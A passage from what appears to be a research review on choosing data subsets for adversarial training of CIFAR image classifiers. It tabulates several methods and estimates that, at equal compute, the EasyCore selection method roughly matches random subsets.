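| Same | Loss early in the same run | 40% | AutoAttack | −8.22 | 0.5 |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, TRADES | Gradients under attack | 50% | Similar to training attack | Positive, size not given | 0.5 |
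| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10, TRADES | Gradients or validation loss under attack | 30% | AutoAttack | No random baseline | 0.3 |
| Maroto and Frossard, CIFAR-10 and synthetic images | Distance from a robust network's boundary | About 80% | Carlini–Wagner | +0.15 | Full run plus scoring |

A random subset of the same size is too easy a comparison when scoring costs extra, because the same computing would pay for a larger random subset. For EasyCore we can estimate how much difference this makes. Its scoring run costs about as much as adversarial training on another 18% of the images. Ramesh and colleagues report uniform selection at several sizes, and robust accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. Reading off the accuracy for the larger random subset gives:

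| Dataset and share kept | EasyCore | Uniform, same size | Uniform, same total cost (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 38.7 | 36.3 | 42.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 48.0 | 46.3 | 48.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 19.9 | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 25.5 | 22.4 | 24.5 |

With equal compute, EasyCore no longer beats random selection on CIFAR-10 and leads by about a point on CIFAR-100. It would compare better if the scoring run were shorter or the ranking were reused for several models. Training on the full dataset for fewer epochs could work better than training on either kind of subset, because it can also reduce robust overfitting.
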